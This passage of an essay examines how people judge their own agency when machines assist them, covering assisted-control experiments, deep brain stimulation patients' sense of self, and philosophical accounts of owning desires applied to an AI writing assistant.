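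The two experiments by Didion and colleagues show how poorly the measure can reflect control. In the second, 50 people (47 in the final analysis) played an online game in which a ghost moved left or right to win or lose ten points. In one condition, the player pressed the left or right arrow key, a synthetic voice repeated the direction, and the ghost moved that way. In the other, the player pressed the space bar and the computer picked the direction at random. Players then estimated either the time from their key press to the voice or the time from the voice to the movement. After every 18 trials, they rated how much they had caused the ghost's movement.

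Players' estimates were the same whether they had chosen the direction or the computer had picked it at random, but their ratings differed. They mostly credited themselves when they had chosen, and mostly did not when they had pressed the space bar, even if they won points. So the simple rating question reflected whether the result depended on the player's choice, while the supposedly more objective estimates did not. The causal-belief objection would explain this, since the key press triggered the voice in both conditions.

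Players judged the first interval to be shorter than the second, relative to the true lengths. Didion and colleagues conclude that people feel agency over what the computer does in response but not over the final outcome, which agrees with an earlier study in which one person gave a signal and another acted on it. The conclusion is plausible but goes a little beyond the data. The first interval began with the player's own key press and the second with the computer's voice, so the second did not measure the link between the player's action and the outcome. Didion and colleagues also analysed the errors that remained after a statistical adjustment for interval length. These errors average about zero across the data set, so if one interval comes out short, the other must come out long. The difference of about 74 milliseconds between the intervals is therefore better supported than the claim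 that only one of them shrank. However, Didion and colleagues report that unadjusted errors in their first experiment showed a similar pattern.

They recommend that designers make people stop and reflect before they instruct a computer, because people who act on feeling alone may not take responsibility for the outcome. That advice depends on people's judgement being reliable, as it was in a game where everyone could see which key did what. But people are also open to suggestion. Didion and colleagues cite an experiment by Obhi and Hall in which people acted together with a computer and judged that they had caused an outcome when the researchers told them so, though they showed no binding.

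### When a machine helps

The sense of agency sometimes falls steadily as a machine does more, as it should if it tracks control closely. People who steered a robotic arm with varying amounts of help felt less in control as the machine's share rose. In 2012, David Coyle and colleagues found something similar with computer assistance, using binding to measure the sense of agency. According to Didion and colleagues' summary, a low level of help left the sense of agency intact, but a high level reduced it even though it helped people reach their goals. Bruno Berberian and colleagues reported a similar loss in 2012 with automated air traffic control.

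But good results can raise the sense of agency even when a machine produces them. In 2017, Kazuya Inoue and colleagues had people steer a dot to a goal by pressing keys while a computer helped them. People felt more in control as their performance improved, even when the researchers had told them about the help. On the inference account, knowing about another cause should have reduced the feeling. The knowledge was apparently too general to do so, since the players could not tell which successful moves were the computer's.

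These findings conflict less than they appear to. The user can see and feel the mismatch when assistance pulls a robotic arm away from her command, but when it only makes the dot arrive sooner, she gets the result she wanted and takes it as her own success. A designer could therefore raise users' ratings of how much in control they feel by hiding the assistance better, while their actual control stayed the same or shrank.

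Andrea Serino and colleagues studied a man with paralysed limbs and an implant in his motor cortex. The implant decoded the movement he was attempting, and electrodes on his arm made his own muscles carry it out. The researchers sometimes made the movement he felt or the hand he saw differ from the decoded command. They reported in 2022 that he felt more agency when the feedback agreed with the command, and that activity in his motor cortex reflected the mismatches. But he could compare only his intention with the result, so his reports could not show whether a mismatch came from a decoding error. His intention and the result would also have matched if the machine had guessed the right movement from his habits instead of his brain signals.

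Electrical muscle stimulation can produce such a match. Shunichi Kasahara, Jun Nishida and Pedro Lopes (2019) attached electrodes to people's arms and had them tap as soon as they saw a signal. When the pulse came very early, it moved the finger before the person was ready, and people felt that the machine had made the tap. When the pulse came only slightly before the person would have tapped, the tap was still faster than an unaided one, but people could feel that they had made it themselves. The comparator model explains this well, because the movement came when the person already expected to make it.

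In that experiment, the machine started the final movement, and the person had wanted it. Whether she controlled it depends on what would have happened if she had changed her mind. If she decided not to tap just after the signal appeared and the pulse fired anyway, her finger would still move, and she would feel a loss of control that was also present on the earlier trials. Mueller and colleagues place such devices on a spectrum from gentle prompts, which leave the final decision to the user, to interventions she can hardly resist. A well-timed pulse may feel like a gentle prompt even when she can hardly resist it.

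Feeling that a device is part of one's body is different from feeling in control of it. In *Breathe with Me*, Wald, Maimon and colleagues (2025) had 26 people operate a robotic arm with a game controller while the arm also rose and fell slightly, following either the user's own breathing or a recording of someone else's. When the arm followed their own breathing, people's ratings of it as part of their body rose from 2.12 to 2.59 on a seven-point scale, but their ratings of agency did not change significantly. Even the higher ownership score is well below the middle of the scale, but it shows that a designer can make a machine feel more like part of its user without giving her more control over it.

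People have to judge whether a text is their own without the muscle and joint signals that they can compare with a prediction when they move. Fiona Draxler and colleagues found that people who received a text from a language model often did not feel that they owned it, but also refrained from naming the AI when they presented the text publicly. They called this the AI ghostwriter effect. It persisted when the model imitated the person's own style. People felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text.

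So in private, these writers felt more ownership when they had contributed more, but what they told the public did not match what they felt. Someone who wants to know how much of a message an AI wrote will learn little from the name at the bottom, and would do better to ask the sender in a setting where an honest answer carries no penalty. Even then, a sender who calls the message their own may mean that they agree with it. Some writers in Röttger's study preferred the AI's paragraph because it reflected their opinion better, which could be true even if the AI had written every word.

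### How much is a report worth?

A person's report of being in control is evidence of control to the extent that people give such reports more often when they are in control than when they are not. Suppose a woman uses a brain-computer interface with a copilot, and tests show that she says "I did that" after 90 percent of the movements she determined and 60 percent of those the copilot determined. If each determines half of the movements, her claim raises the probability that a movement was hers from 50 to 60 percent. The same claim is less likely to be correct when the copilot determines a larger share. If it determines nine movements in ten, her claim raises the probability only from 10 to about 14 percent.

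Her denials are more informative. She says "that wasn't me" after 10 percent of her own movements and 40 percent of the machine's, so a denial quadruples the odds that the machine was responsible. If both kinds of movement are equally common, the probability rises from 50 to 80 percent. These rates are invented, and denials can also be wrong, as with the students who credited an ignorant partner with their own answers. But a user who complains that a device is acting on its own has usually noticed a mismatch, and the device's designers should investigate it. A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence that the device is following her intentions.

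A better test records what the person wants before the machine acts, then varies the person's and the machine's contributions separately. For a robotic arm or a cursor, the researcher gives the user a randomly chosen target that the machine has no access to. On some trials, the researcher replaces her live signals with signals recorded in another session, without telling her. Suppose there are eight targets, so that guessing would succeed in one trial out of eight. If the device reaches the right target 80 percent of the time with her live signals and 13 percent of the time with the recorded ones, her live signals account for the difference. If it succeeds equally often with both, she did not determine the target, even if she felt strongly that she had. On other trials, the researcher tells her to stop or change targets midway, which shows how late she can still intervene.

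In a test with a writing assistant, the user could first write a short note of what she means to say and keep it where the assistant cannot read it. The researcher would then randomly vary which model makes the suggestions. If her messages keep to the main point of her notes whichever model she gets, she controls that point. If they drift towards what each model tends to propose, the assistant controls it, even if she approved every message. The researcher would have to score the wording and the main point separately, because the wording could depend on the model while the point depends on her.

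A version of the face experiment could measure whether she checks what she approves. With her general consent beforehand, the program would occasionally replace her chosen reply with another and record whether she caught the switch before sending. It would also have to count how often she objected to unaltered replies, since a person who rejects everything would catch every switch. The switches would have to be rare, because Johansson and colleagues found that people who noticed one became suspicious and watched more closely. A test with many switches would therefore measure how well she checks when she is more alert than usual.

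Reports are still useful in such tests because no instrument can directly measure what a person intends, and the private note is itself a report. It is more useful than a rating given afterwards because the result can't have influenced it. But it can't show where the intention came from. If an assistant persuaded her last week that she should decline more invitations, she will write "decline" this week as her own idea, and the test will count the refusal as hers.

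## Do people with brain stimulators feel that they are still themselves?

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) can change what someone wants with an electric current, before she has read or decided anything, while a writing assistant can do so only through the words she reads. A user whose speech implant prints the wrong name still knows which name she meant and can object. But if a stimulator makes someone more careless, she may care too little to see any reason to object.

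### How a stimulator works and who sets it

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain and connect them to a battery-powered pulse generator, usually in the chest. Doctors use DBS mainly for Parkinson's disease, which makes movement slow, stiff and shaky. They also use it experimentally for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have unwanted, frightening thoughts or feel driven to perform rituals such as washing and checking. A clinician programs the generator from outside the body, choosing which electrode contacts are active and at what voltage. The best settings differ between patients, and finding them can take months, as de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2015) explain in *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*.

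Most stimulators are open-loop, meaning they deliver the same pulses, whatever the brain is doing, until somebody changes the settings. Closed-loop stimulation adjusts itself to recorded brain activity. The version for Parkinson's disease, called adaptive deep brain stimulation (DBS), usually responds to a brain rhythm called beta activity. *At home monitoring of chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Cui, Choi and colleagues, 2026) links exaggerated beta activity to worse movement symptoms.

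The rule for setting the current from the recording can be very simple. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes a "dual threshold" rule with an upper and a lower bound. For example, a clinician might set the bounds at 20 and 30 units of beta activity and let the current vary between 2 and 3 milliamps. When beta activity rises above 30, the device raises the current towards 3. When it falls below 20, the device lowers the current towards 2. Between the two bounds, it leaves the current unchanged.

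The patient does not start these adjustments. They depend on a rhythm in her brain, not on anything she is trying to express, so deciding to stand up affects the current only if it changes that rhythm. The clinician sets the bounds and the limits within the range the manufacturer's software allows.

### Changing what a person wants

When a stimulator for OCD is set well, its effects often begin within seconds or minutes. One patient quoted in *The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD* had been thinking about everything her illness prevented when the stimulator came on. She said that "two minutes later, I was thriving". Two of the people de Haan and colleagues interviewed suddenly saw the doctors around the table as ordinary human beings and no longer felt in awe of them.

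A man the researchers call Adrian had always said yes to his boss, even to impossible assignments, because he was terrified of losing his job. After his operation, he refused one and found he was not afraid.

Adrian was in control if we ask only whether his answer depended on his intention, because he would have said yes if he had wanted to. But his intention apparently depended on the stimulator, which we can see by applying the test of dependence again, this time keeping the boss's request the same and changing the voltage. A stimulator can help to produce an intention, whereas a robotic arm or a speech implant can distort one as it is carried out.

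That alone does not mean Adrian lost control. His fear had determined his answers for decades, and he had not chosen that either. Whether the stimulator restored his control or replaced one outside influence with another depends partly on which state was his own. Researchers have asked patients about this.

### More themselves, or less

In *Becoming more oneself?* (2017), de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues report what the same 18 OCD patients said when asked whether they had changed as a person. The patients were 26 to 65 years old and had received their implants six months to seven and a half years earlier, all at one hospital in Amsterdam. A philosopher not involved in their treatment interviewed them, usually for about an hour and a half.

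Thirteen patients with OCD felt that they had become more themselves, four felt unchanged, and one felt less herself. A woman the researchers call Lea said she used to stand behind her compulsions and was now in front of them. Counting only yes and no answers would not have shown what some patients meant, because the question of whether they had changed was ambiguous. Some said they had become a completely different person and others said they had not changed at all, but both meant that they were finally who they were without OCD.

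Some participants also felt estranged from themselves, though usually only from one feeling or habit. One woman's sexual desire increased so much that she felt "as if there was someone standing next to me who has this". After her therapist changed the settings, she said, "now it's me again". She was still the only participant who felt less herself overall, because she had become short-tempered and could no longer do several things at once. A therapist who had known her since she was 15 agreed that this had not been like her.

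People can dislike a change in themselves without finding it alien. Janet, another participant, lost friends because she had started to speak her mind, and she regretted being less interested in other people. Yet she thought this was probably who she really was, and that OCD had made her adapt too much to everyone else.

The researchers deliberately chose people with varied experiences, and therapists sometimes recommended patients who could describe theirs well. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the kinds of change that occur than of the proportion of OCD patients who would feel restored, which may differ from 13 in 18.

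Parkinson's patients do not usually want treatment to change their personality, so a change in how they feel or behave is more likely to be unwelcome. In *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease*, Schüpbach and colleagues (2006) assessed 29 patients before surgery and again 18 to 24 months later, using rating scales and open interviews. Movement, daily activities and quality of life improved, but social adjustment did not. Marital conflicts occurred in 17 of 24 couples, and only 9 of the 16 patients who had worked before the operation went back to work. Patients also had difficulties with how they saw themselves and their bodies. A successful operation can therefore leave a person's life in disorder, but having marital conflicts or not returning to work is not the same as feeling like someone else.

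Gilbert and colleagues found signs of estrangement in a separate study of 17 people with DBS. Patients who had felt more alienated by their illness before surgery felt more estranged from themselves afterwards. So some apparent effects of the device may depend on how patients saw themselves before surgery.

### Who can judge whether a state is hers?

Twelve of the OCD patients wondered how to tell a side effect from their real selves. Nine of them compared their present behaviour with how they had been before the illness, which is hard for someone who fell ill as a child. Some relied on people who had known them for a long time. Adrian noticed that he now did things his father used to do, and took this as a sign that the behaviour was his own. One woman judged by whether the change felt good.

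The stimulator may also affect the judgement itself. De Haan and colleagues cite a study of 40 Parkinson's patients whose relatives noticed that they had become more impulsive and less thoughtful after surgery, while the patients reported no such change. In the OCD group, seven people had a short period of unusually high spirits and energy after a change in settings, and most of them wished it had lasted longer. Approval from someone in that state is weak evidence that it suits her, because the state may affect her judgement.

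In a 2017 article on closed-loop stimulation for psychiatric illness, Sara Goering and colleagues raised the concern that someone whose stimulator adjusts itself might doubt whether a feeling or an action was really hers. They proposed an answer based on relational agency, the idea that people develop and maintain their capacity to act as themselves with help from others, such as family, friends and clinicians. These people can also help a patient judge whether a new state belongs to her. In *Neurotechnology ethics and relational agency*, Goering, Brown and Klein (2021) extend the discussion to brain devices more generally and argue that agency is central to a person's identity, authenticity and autonomy.

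Several of the Amsterdam patients already did what this account recommends. One man was glad when his older sister said she could once again see the cheerful, mischievous boy she had grown up with. The woman with the short temper trusted her own impression more after her old therapist confirmed it.

Adrian and his wife judged the change in him differently. He estimated that he had lost about 95 percent of his compulsions, and he felt that he had become the man he would have been without OCD. His wife was glad that he suffered less but said, "This is not the man I married". She reported that he talked to strangers in shops and did not notice when he annoyed people. She may have seen changes that he could not. But his OCD began when he was 13, so she had married a man who already had it and could not compare him with the healthy adult he might have been. People close to a patient may also have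 their own reasons to prefer one answer. Some of Janet's friends said she wasn't Janet any more, but she had stopped putting up with their unkind remarks.

Relational agency therefore explains why a patient should consult others better than it explains whom she should believe when they disagree. *Neuroessentialism in discussions about the impact of closed loop technologies on agency*, a published reply to Goering's article, also called for clearer concepts of agency and identity. In practice, the clinician often has to decide, weighing the patient's view against the family's, and is also the one who can change the settings. Adrian's doctors tried other settings, but the compulsions returned at once.

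Open disagreement may be unusual. In *Triple perspective*, 25 Parkinson's patients, their caregivers and their neurologists separately rated the benefit six months after surgery. All three groups put the psychological improvement at about 60 percent on average, and their ratings of individual patients agreed moderately well. But Adrian's wife might also have reported a large improvement, because the groups rated benefit, not whether the patient was still the same person.

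### Does the stimulation cause the change?

By 2018, philosophers had written a great deal about deep brain stimulation (DBS) and personality. Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen argued that this literature had become a bubble, in which authors built on one another's claims that DBS changes personality but had very little data. *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) summarises their findings that only 12.5 percent of first-hand studies provided significant evidence of a link between DBS and personality change, and that the eight studies that had investigated it all lacked a control group. Many other claims rested on reports of single cases.

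Without a control group, several other causes could explain a change:

- The illness itself. Parkinson's disease continues to progress after surgery.
- Other treatment. The Amsterdam patients had behavioural therapy along with DBS, and many psychiatric patients continue to take medication at lower doses.
- Hope and attention. In one trial of DBS for depression, 3 of 15 patients improved substantially with real stimulation and 2 of 14 with sham stimulation, though a later trial did find a difference.
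- Sudden recovery. Someone who has spent twenty years on rituals has to find friends, work and opinions, and would have to do so after any cure.

The difficulty of adjusting to life after symptoms ease could account for much of what patients report as a new self. *Identity challenges and 'burden of normality' after DBS for severe OCD*, a case study based on interviews with a patient and his father, calls this difficulty the "burden of normality". One Amsterdam patient finally had time to meet friends but discovered that she had none left. Deep brain stimulation (DBS) may make the adjustment harder than other treatments do because it can work so quickly that patients and their families have little time to adapt.

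A comparison with a drug treatment suggests that some personality changes after DBS have little to do with the stimulation. *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* covers 17 Parkinson's patients with DBS and 15 with a pump that delivers medicine into the intestine. Eleven of the DBS patients (65 percent) said they had become less conscientious, and so did ten of the pump patients (67 percent). Without the pump group, readers could easily have blamed the stimulator. However, the groups were small and not randomized, and patients had to remember what they had been like before treatment.

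Pugh and colleagues accept that changes in personality after DBS are relatively rare and that the field needs better data. But they doubt that the trials Gilbert's group asked for could always identify the cause. Stimulators have the advantage that researchers can assess the same patient with the current on and off. Suppose that any change in the patient's sense of self disappears when the current is off. What this reveals depends on what else happened while it was on:

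| Symptoms improve with the current on | Sense of self changes with the current on | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The stimulation probably changes the self directly |
| Yes | No | Recovery does not have to change the self |
| Yes | Yes | Either the stimulation or the recovery could be the cause |

Most reported cases seem to belong in the last row. To separate the two causes there, researchers would need a comparison group of people who had recovered just as much from an equally severe illness without DBS. Such people are hard to find because doctors often offer DBS only after other treatments have failed.

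Adrian's case fits that row, because his compulsions and his new behaviour came and went together. The case of the woman whose sexual desire had increased is closer to the first row, because a change in settings removed the unwanted desire and she still counted as someone the treatment had helped. This suggests the current had caused the desire directly, perhaps by reaching tissue next to the intended target. Newer electrodes can steer the current, so researchers could test such explanations more systematically.

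Pugh and colleagues also think the cause matters less than whether the change is good or bad for the patient. That seems right for someone deciding whether to have DBS, if she has no other effective treatment. But for a patient who already has a stimulator, the cause helps determine the remedy. If the current makes her short-tempered, the clinician can try another setting, but if she is struggling to rebuild her life, a new setting will not help and counselling might.

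They point out another difference that affects control. A pill wears off, so a patient regularly experiences herself with less of the drug and has to decide to take the next dose. Stimulation often continues unless someone stops it, and the patient usually decides whether to stop it while the current is on. If stimulation makes her worry less, she may also be less likely to question it.

### An implant that only gave warnings

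A device can change someone's sense of self without stimulating the brain. For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the 15 people in Australia who had received an implant that predicted epileptic seizures. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded activity, and a program trained on each patient's patterns estimated the risk of a seizure. A handheld unit warned patients with lights and sounds so they could take medicine or move to a safe place.

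Four of the six gained confidence or felt more in control. One of them could go ahead and do what he wanted, such as playing cricket. A fifth ignored the warnings and carried on as before. The sixth, whom Gilbert and colleagues call Patient 3, said the device made her feel she had no control. She had always pretended that her epilepsy did not exist, and now the device kept reminding her of it. She became depressed, as she had been before the trial.

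Patient 6, at the other extreme, found the device alien at first but grew into it until, she said, "it was me, it became me". She could bake and shower safely, slept better and made decisions without worrying about what might happen. She also said that "nothing could stop me". Gilbert and colleagues regard this as a possible sign that she had come to overestimate her abilities, but acknowledge that interviews alone cannot show whether she had.

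The implant delivered no current to the brain, so neither woman's experience can be a direct effect of stimulation. It gave them new information, and the effect depended on what each could do with it. Patient 6 could plan her day around the forecasts. Patient 3 described the unit as always beeping and always red, so the light gave her almost no information about when to be careful. Both patients still made their own decisions, but Patient 6's increased control depended on the accuracy of the predictions. If the device had missed a seizure, she might have been in the shower when it happened because she trusted the forecast.

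### When the stimulator adjusts itself

Before adaptive DBS was on the market, Klein and colleagues (2016) used a focus group and telephone interviews to ask 15 people with ordinary stimulators what they thought of a closed-loop device (described in the review *Using brain-computer interfaces*). Some participants welcomed the idea and expected it to help them express themselves better. Others feared that it would distort their sense of self, or that people would hold the device responsible for what they said and did. None of them had used such a device, so their answers show patients' hopes and fears rather than its actual effects.

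The US Food and Drug Administration approved Medtronic's adaptive system for Parkinson's disease in February 2025. The main trial, ADAPT-PD, enrolled 68 people who already had deep brain stimulation. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a 2026 review, reports that the researchers excluded about a third of the participants from the analysis because these people could not tolerate adaptive stimulation or their brain signal was too poor. Forty-three of the 68 chose to stay on adaptive stimulation for the longer follow-up. Those who went back to constant stimulation left the study, so later satisfaction ratings come mostly from people who liked the adaptive version.

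Smaller studies also found that most patients preferred adaptive deep brain stimulation (DBS). In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, eight people rated themselves at home during two weeks of each kind of stimulation. They reported better overall well-being with adaptive DBS, and six kept it. But they knew which kind they were receiving, so their expectations may have influenced the ratings. The researchers also had to correct cases where interference in the recording made the device adapt wrongly.

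These results cover symptoms, well-being and preference, but not whether patients felt more or less in control. A patient could sensibly choose adaptive DBS because she moves better, even if she feels no more in charge of it than before. The question may also matter less in Parkinson's disease, where the device mainly regulates movement, than in depression. One person with depression has already received a closed-loop stimulator that responded to a brain signal associated with the symptoms, and the depression improved quickly. If such a device also responded to ordinary grief, it could reduce sadness that the person had good reason to feel and did not want to lose.

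Most adaptive stimulators contain very little AI. A rule that compares one number with two thresholds doesn't learn or model what the patient wants, so it is more like a thermostat than a writing assistant. The seizure-warning implant did learn from its user's brain, but it could only give her warnings.

Stimulators may eventually tune themselves. With that aim, *Transformer-based long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson's disease* tests the type of neural network behind chatbots on recordings from four patients, to forecast how their beta activity will develop over months. Three of the four preferred adaptive stimulation. The fourth went back to constant stimulation because tremor returned whenever the current fell towards its lower limit, and clinicians had needed to keep the device's range narrow. A self-tuning generator would take over some decisions about settings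 that clinicians now make, and its designers would have to decide whether a clinician approves each new setting before the patient feels its effects.

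## If a person approves of an AI's idea on reflection, is it their own?

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gives the best-known philosophical account of what makes a desire a person's own. On this account, a desire is someone's own if she wants it to move her, regardless of where the desire came from.

Frankfurt starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. He imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand them better, but does not want to take the drug. The doctor has a second-order desire, a desire to have a certain desire. If he also wanted the craving to determine what he did, he would have what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

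Frankfurt then compares three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants his desire to abstain to win, so when he takes the drug, he can say that a force other than his own made him do it. The wanton addict does not care which of his desires wins. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. He could not stop even if he wanted to, but Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug of his own free will, because the desire that moves him is the one he wants.

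So on Frankfurt's account, a person can own a desire that she neither started nor could resist. Adrian, who lost his fear of his boss after his brain operation, would own his refusal as long as he wanted to be someone who refuses. Frankfurt also allows a person to give this approval capriciously, without seriously considering what is at stake. Reflective endorsement is a stricter standard because it requires a person to consider a desire or intention she finds she has before approving of it.

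In the 1970s, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin added the condition that the approval must be free of undue influence. He called this procedural independence because, as *Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025) explains, it concerns the procedure by which people come to identify a desire as their own. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Autonomy, ethical* lists outside manipulation of someone's deliberation, social conditioning and psychological disorder among the things that can interfere with critical reflection.

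### A letter of resignation

Suppose that Nadia works for an insurance company and complains to her AI assistant about her week. It proposes that she resign, and drafts the letter. She approves the letter and sends it. Here are four versions of what led up to this:

- Old wish: she had wanted to leave for a year but had told nobody.
- New wish, examined: she had never thought of leaving. She spends two weeks checking her savings and talking to colleagues, finds that one of the assistant's reasons is false, and still decides to go.
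- New wish, unexamined: she had never thought of leaving, but likes the sound of the letter and sends it that evening.
- New standards: for a year, the assistant has asked her every evening how much she grew that day. She used to judge a job by its pay and the people, and now judges it by growth. She considers the proposal for two weeks by that standard and decides to go.

| Version | Is the wish hers for Frankfurt? | Is it hers for Dworkin? |
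|---|---|---|
| Old wish | Yes, if she wants it to move her | Yes, unless someone pressured her into approving |
| New wish, examined | Yes | Yes |
| New wish, unexamined | Yes, if she really wants it to move her | Only if the assistant did not mislead or pressure her |
| New standards | Yes | Probably not, if she had no chance to judge the change in her standards |

In the version where Nadia examined the idea, it would never have come up if she had used a different assistant, but the decision depended on her. She would have stayed if her savings had been too small. She did more than approve the proposal, because she tested it against facts the assistant hadn't supplied.

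Having had a wish before is weaker evidence that it is one's own than it seems. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, warn that a personalised assistant could keep reinforcing a user's existing preferences, making it harder for her to realise that she wants something different. If Nadia had discussed her wish with the assistant every week, those conversations might have prolonged a dissatisfaction she would otherwise have got over.

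Careful examination can also go wrong if Nadia misunderstands herself. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on algorithmic filtering, treats self-understanding as a second dimension of authenticity, alongside acting on the desires one wants to act on. She may think she wants a bolder life when she only wants to get away from one manager. She would then approve of her wish to resign because she misunderstands it.

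*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) argues that merely asking someone questions can undermine her autonomy, because a new way of putting a decision can change what she decides even when her options stay the same. So the evening questions in the last version may not be harmless, even though they contain no advice and no claim that Nadia could check. "Are you still growing here?" and "Could you live for six months without pay?" are both fair questions about the same two options, but Nadia may well decide differently depending on which one she is asked.

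### What makes the approval her own?

Frankfurt's account faces the regress objection because approval, in his sense, is itself a desire. If Nadia owns her wish to resign because she wants it to move her, something must make that second desire hers too. A third-order desire could do this, but it would need a fourth-order one, and so on without end.

Frankfurt replied that a decisive commitment ends the series. If Nadia wants without reservation to act on her wish, she no longer faces the further question of whether she wants to want this. In his 1975 paper *Free Agency*, Watson argued that this was arbitrary. A second-order volition is only one more desire, so it adds to the desires in conflict without giving any of them authority. Someone could be as indifferent to her second-order desires as the wanton addict is to his cravings.

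Frankfurt later appealed to a person's satisfaction with her motives, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes as an absence of restlessness or resistance. This standard offers little protection against a persuasive assistant, because a fluent letter that eases each of Nadia's worries could remove her resistance without giving her a better reason to leave.

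Watson's own account distinguishes wanting from valuing. A person's values are the principles and aims that she would say, when calm and honest with herself, define a good and defensible life. He also thought that Frankfurt had misdescribed how people decide. They usually ask which action is most worth taking, and only rarely which of their desires they want to act on. If Nadia concludes that resigning is the best thing to do, she will also want to act on her wish to resign, but the conclusion comes first.

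On this account, the unexamined resignation may not be Nadia's own. If she values security above all and sent the letter in a bad mood, she acted against her values, however much she wanted to send it at the time. Watson notes that some desires, and conditions such as drunkenness, temporarily affect what a person says she values, so it makes sense to ask Nadia again the next morning. But asking again does not help with the new standards, because she will sincerely say, however often she is asked when calm, that growth is what matters in a job.

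### Values that someone else put there

Alfred Mele described a purer case of this kind in his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely long hours and loves it. Beth is just as talented, but has concluded after years of careful thought that other things matter more. Their dean has brainwashers secretly instill Ann's values in Beth. Beth reflects on her new devotion to work and fully approves of it. Like Ann, she passes both Frankfurt's and Watson's tests, but Mele argues that only Ann's devotion is truly her own.

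Watson accepted the difficulty in his introduction to the anthology, where he wrote that Frankfurt's distinctions do not deal with where second-order attitudes come from. He asked whether the conditioned citizens of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* might pass the test. In a footnote, he conceded that the problem applies equally to his own paper.

John Christman's 1991 solution makes ownership depend on a desire's history. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to the process. Her ability to reflect must also have been intact. Beth fails this test because she would have resisted the brainwashers if she had known about them. Christman (2020), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, stresses that endorsement does not count under conditions that effectively prevent reflection.

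To apply the test to Nadia, someone could show her a record of the evening questions. She might say they were useful because she had never thought about growth before, or that she would have switched them off if she had noticed what they were doing. But she now judges the questions by the standard she learned from them. The test therefore has to be based on what she would have said a year ago. Nobody can observe that, though her old messages and friends may give some indication.

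Childhood poses another difficulty for historical accounts, because everyone acquires their first standards long before they can assess them. If that disqualifies a value, nobody owns any, and if it doesn't, a historical account needs a way to distinguish upbringing from brainwashing. One answer depends on which abilities the influence leaves intact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes the view that people whose education removed their ability to question their own attitudes are governed by their "programmers". By this standard, Nadia's new value could still be hers if she can question it and give it up. Beth's case remains difficult because Mele could stipulate that she keeps all her powers of reasoning and that only what she cares about changes.

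Other philosophers accept that Beth's new values are her own. Frankfurt took this view of responsibility in a footnote about the willing addict. He wrote that even if someone else had deliberately made the man an addict, both of them might be fully responsible for his taking the drug. He compared them to two people who flick separate switches at the same moment, when either switch alone would have turned on the light.

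This reply is defensible as an account of responsibility because it doesn't excuse the manipulator. Beth could own her devotion to work and still have a serious complaint against the dean. But as an account of control, it omits the important fact that the dean determined what Beth would approve of. If he had wanted her to be devoted to gardening instead, she would have reflected just as carefully and approved of that.

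### Which state's approval should count?

A deep brain stimulator can leave a patient with two sets of preferences, each present only at certain settings. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man who had received deep brain stimulation for severe Parkinson's disease three years earlier. The stimulation made him manic, with chaotic behaviour, delusions of grandeur and serious debts, and he was no longer competent to make decisions. A mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgement returned, but his movement symptoms left him bedridden, and no setting avoided both problems.

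He seemed to have only two options. Without stimulation, he could live in a nursing home, mentally well but severely disabled. With it, he could live on a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and manage daily activities acceptably. After a thorough ethical evaluation, the doctors relied on the choice he made without stimulation, because they considered him competent in that state. He chose stimulation and, as he wished, was legally committed to a psychiatric hospital.

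The doctors only had to establish in which state he was able to decide, not which state was the real him. Under the law of England and Wales, for example, a patient must be able to understand the relevant information, retain and weigh it, and communicate a decision. This test is a sound basis for choosing between the states when he passes in only one, since a man whose mania prevents him from weighing its harms cannot give informed approval to it. But he was still under pressure when he was competent. He chose while bedridden, and his wish to escape that may have outweighed everything else, though it was also a good reason to want the treatment.

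He approved of being stimulated and accepted the mania that came with it, but that did not mean he approved of everything he would want while manic. If he later wanted to spend money he did not have, his earlier consent would not make that desire his own by Frankfurt's standard. Similarly, Nadia's decision to use an assistant every day does not make every intention it prompts her own.

The doctors' solution fails if a patient is competent in both states but wants something different in each. In *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, Meier and D'Sa (2025) invent such a patient, Ruth, who has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. With her stimulator on, she is low and prefers a simpler operation that leaves the cancer in place. With it off, she is more confident and prefers a harder operation that might remove it.

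Meier and D'Sa recommend asking such patients both with the device on and with it off. If the answers differ, the clinician could follow the answer the patient gives in the state she normally lives in, her latest answer or her earliest. The clinician could also show her the reasons she gave in the other state, or change the treatment options until she chooses the same one in both. Meier and D'Sa do not say that any of these is best in general. They expect that comparing the recorded reasons would give the most detailed picture, but Ruth would always be reading them with the device either on or off, so she has no neutral point of view. They also reject the assumption that the choice made without stimulation is the authentic one, because a stimulator can become part of a person's identity over time.

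Nadia could try something similar by writing down her decision and reasons, avoiding the assistant for two weeks and then deciding again. This should reveal a passing influence, such as a letter that sounded good late in the evening. It probably wouldn't reveal the new standards, because she will still judge jobs by growth when the assistant is off. Meier and D'Sa point out that even a stimulator does not allow a perfect comparison, since the patient remembers what she thought before the switch.

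### Most ideas come from other people

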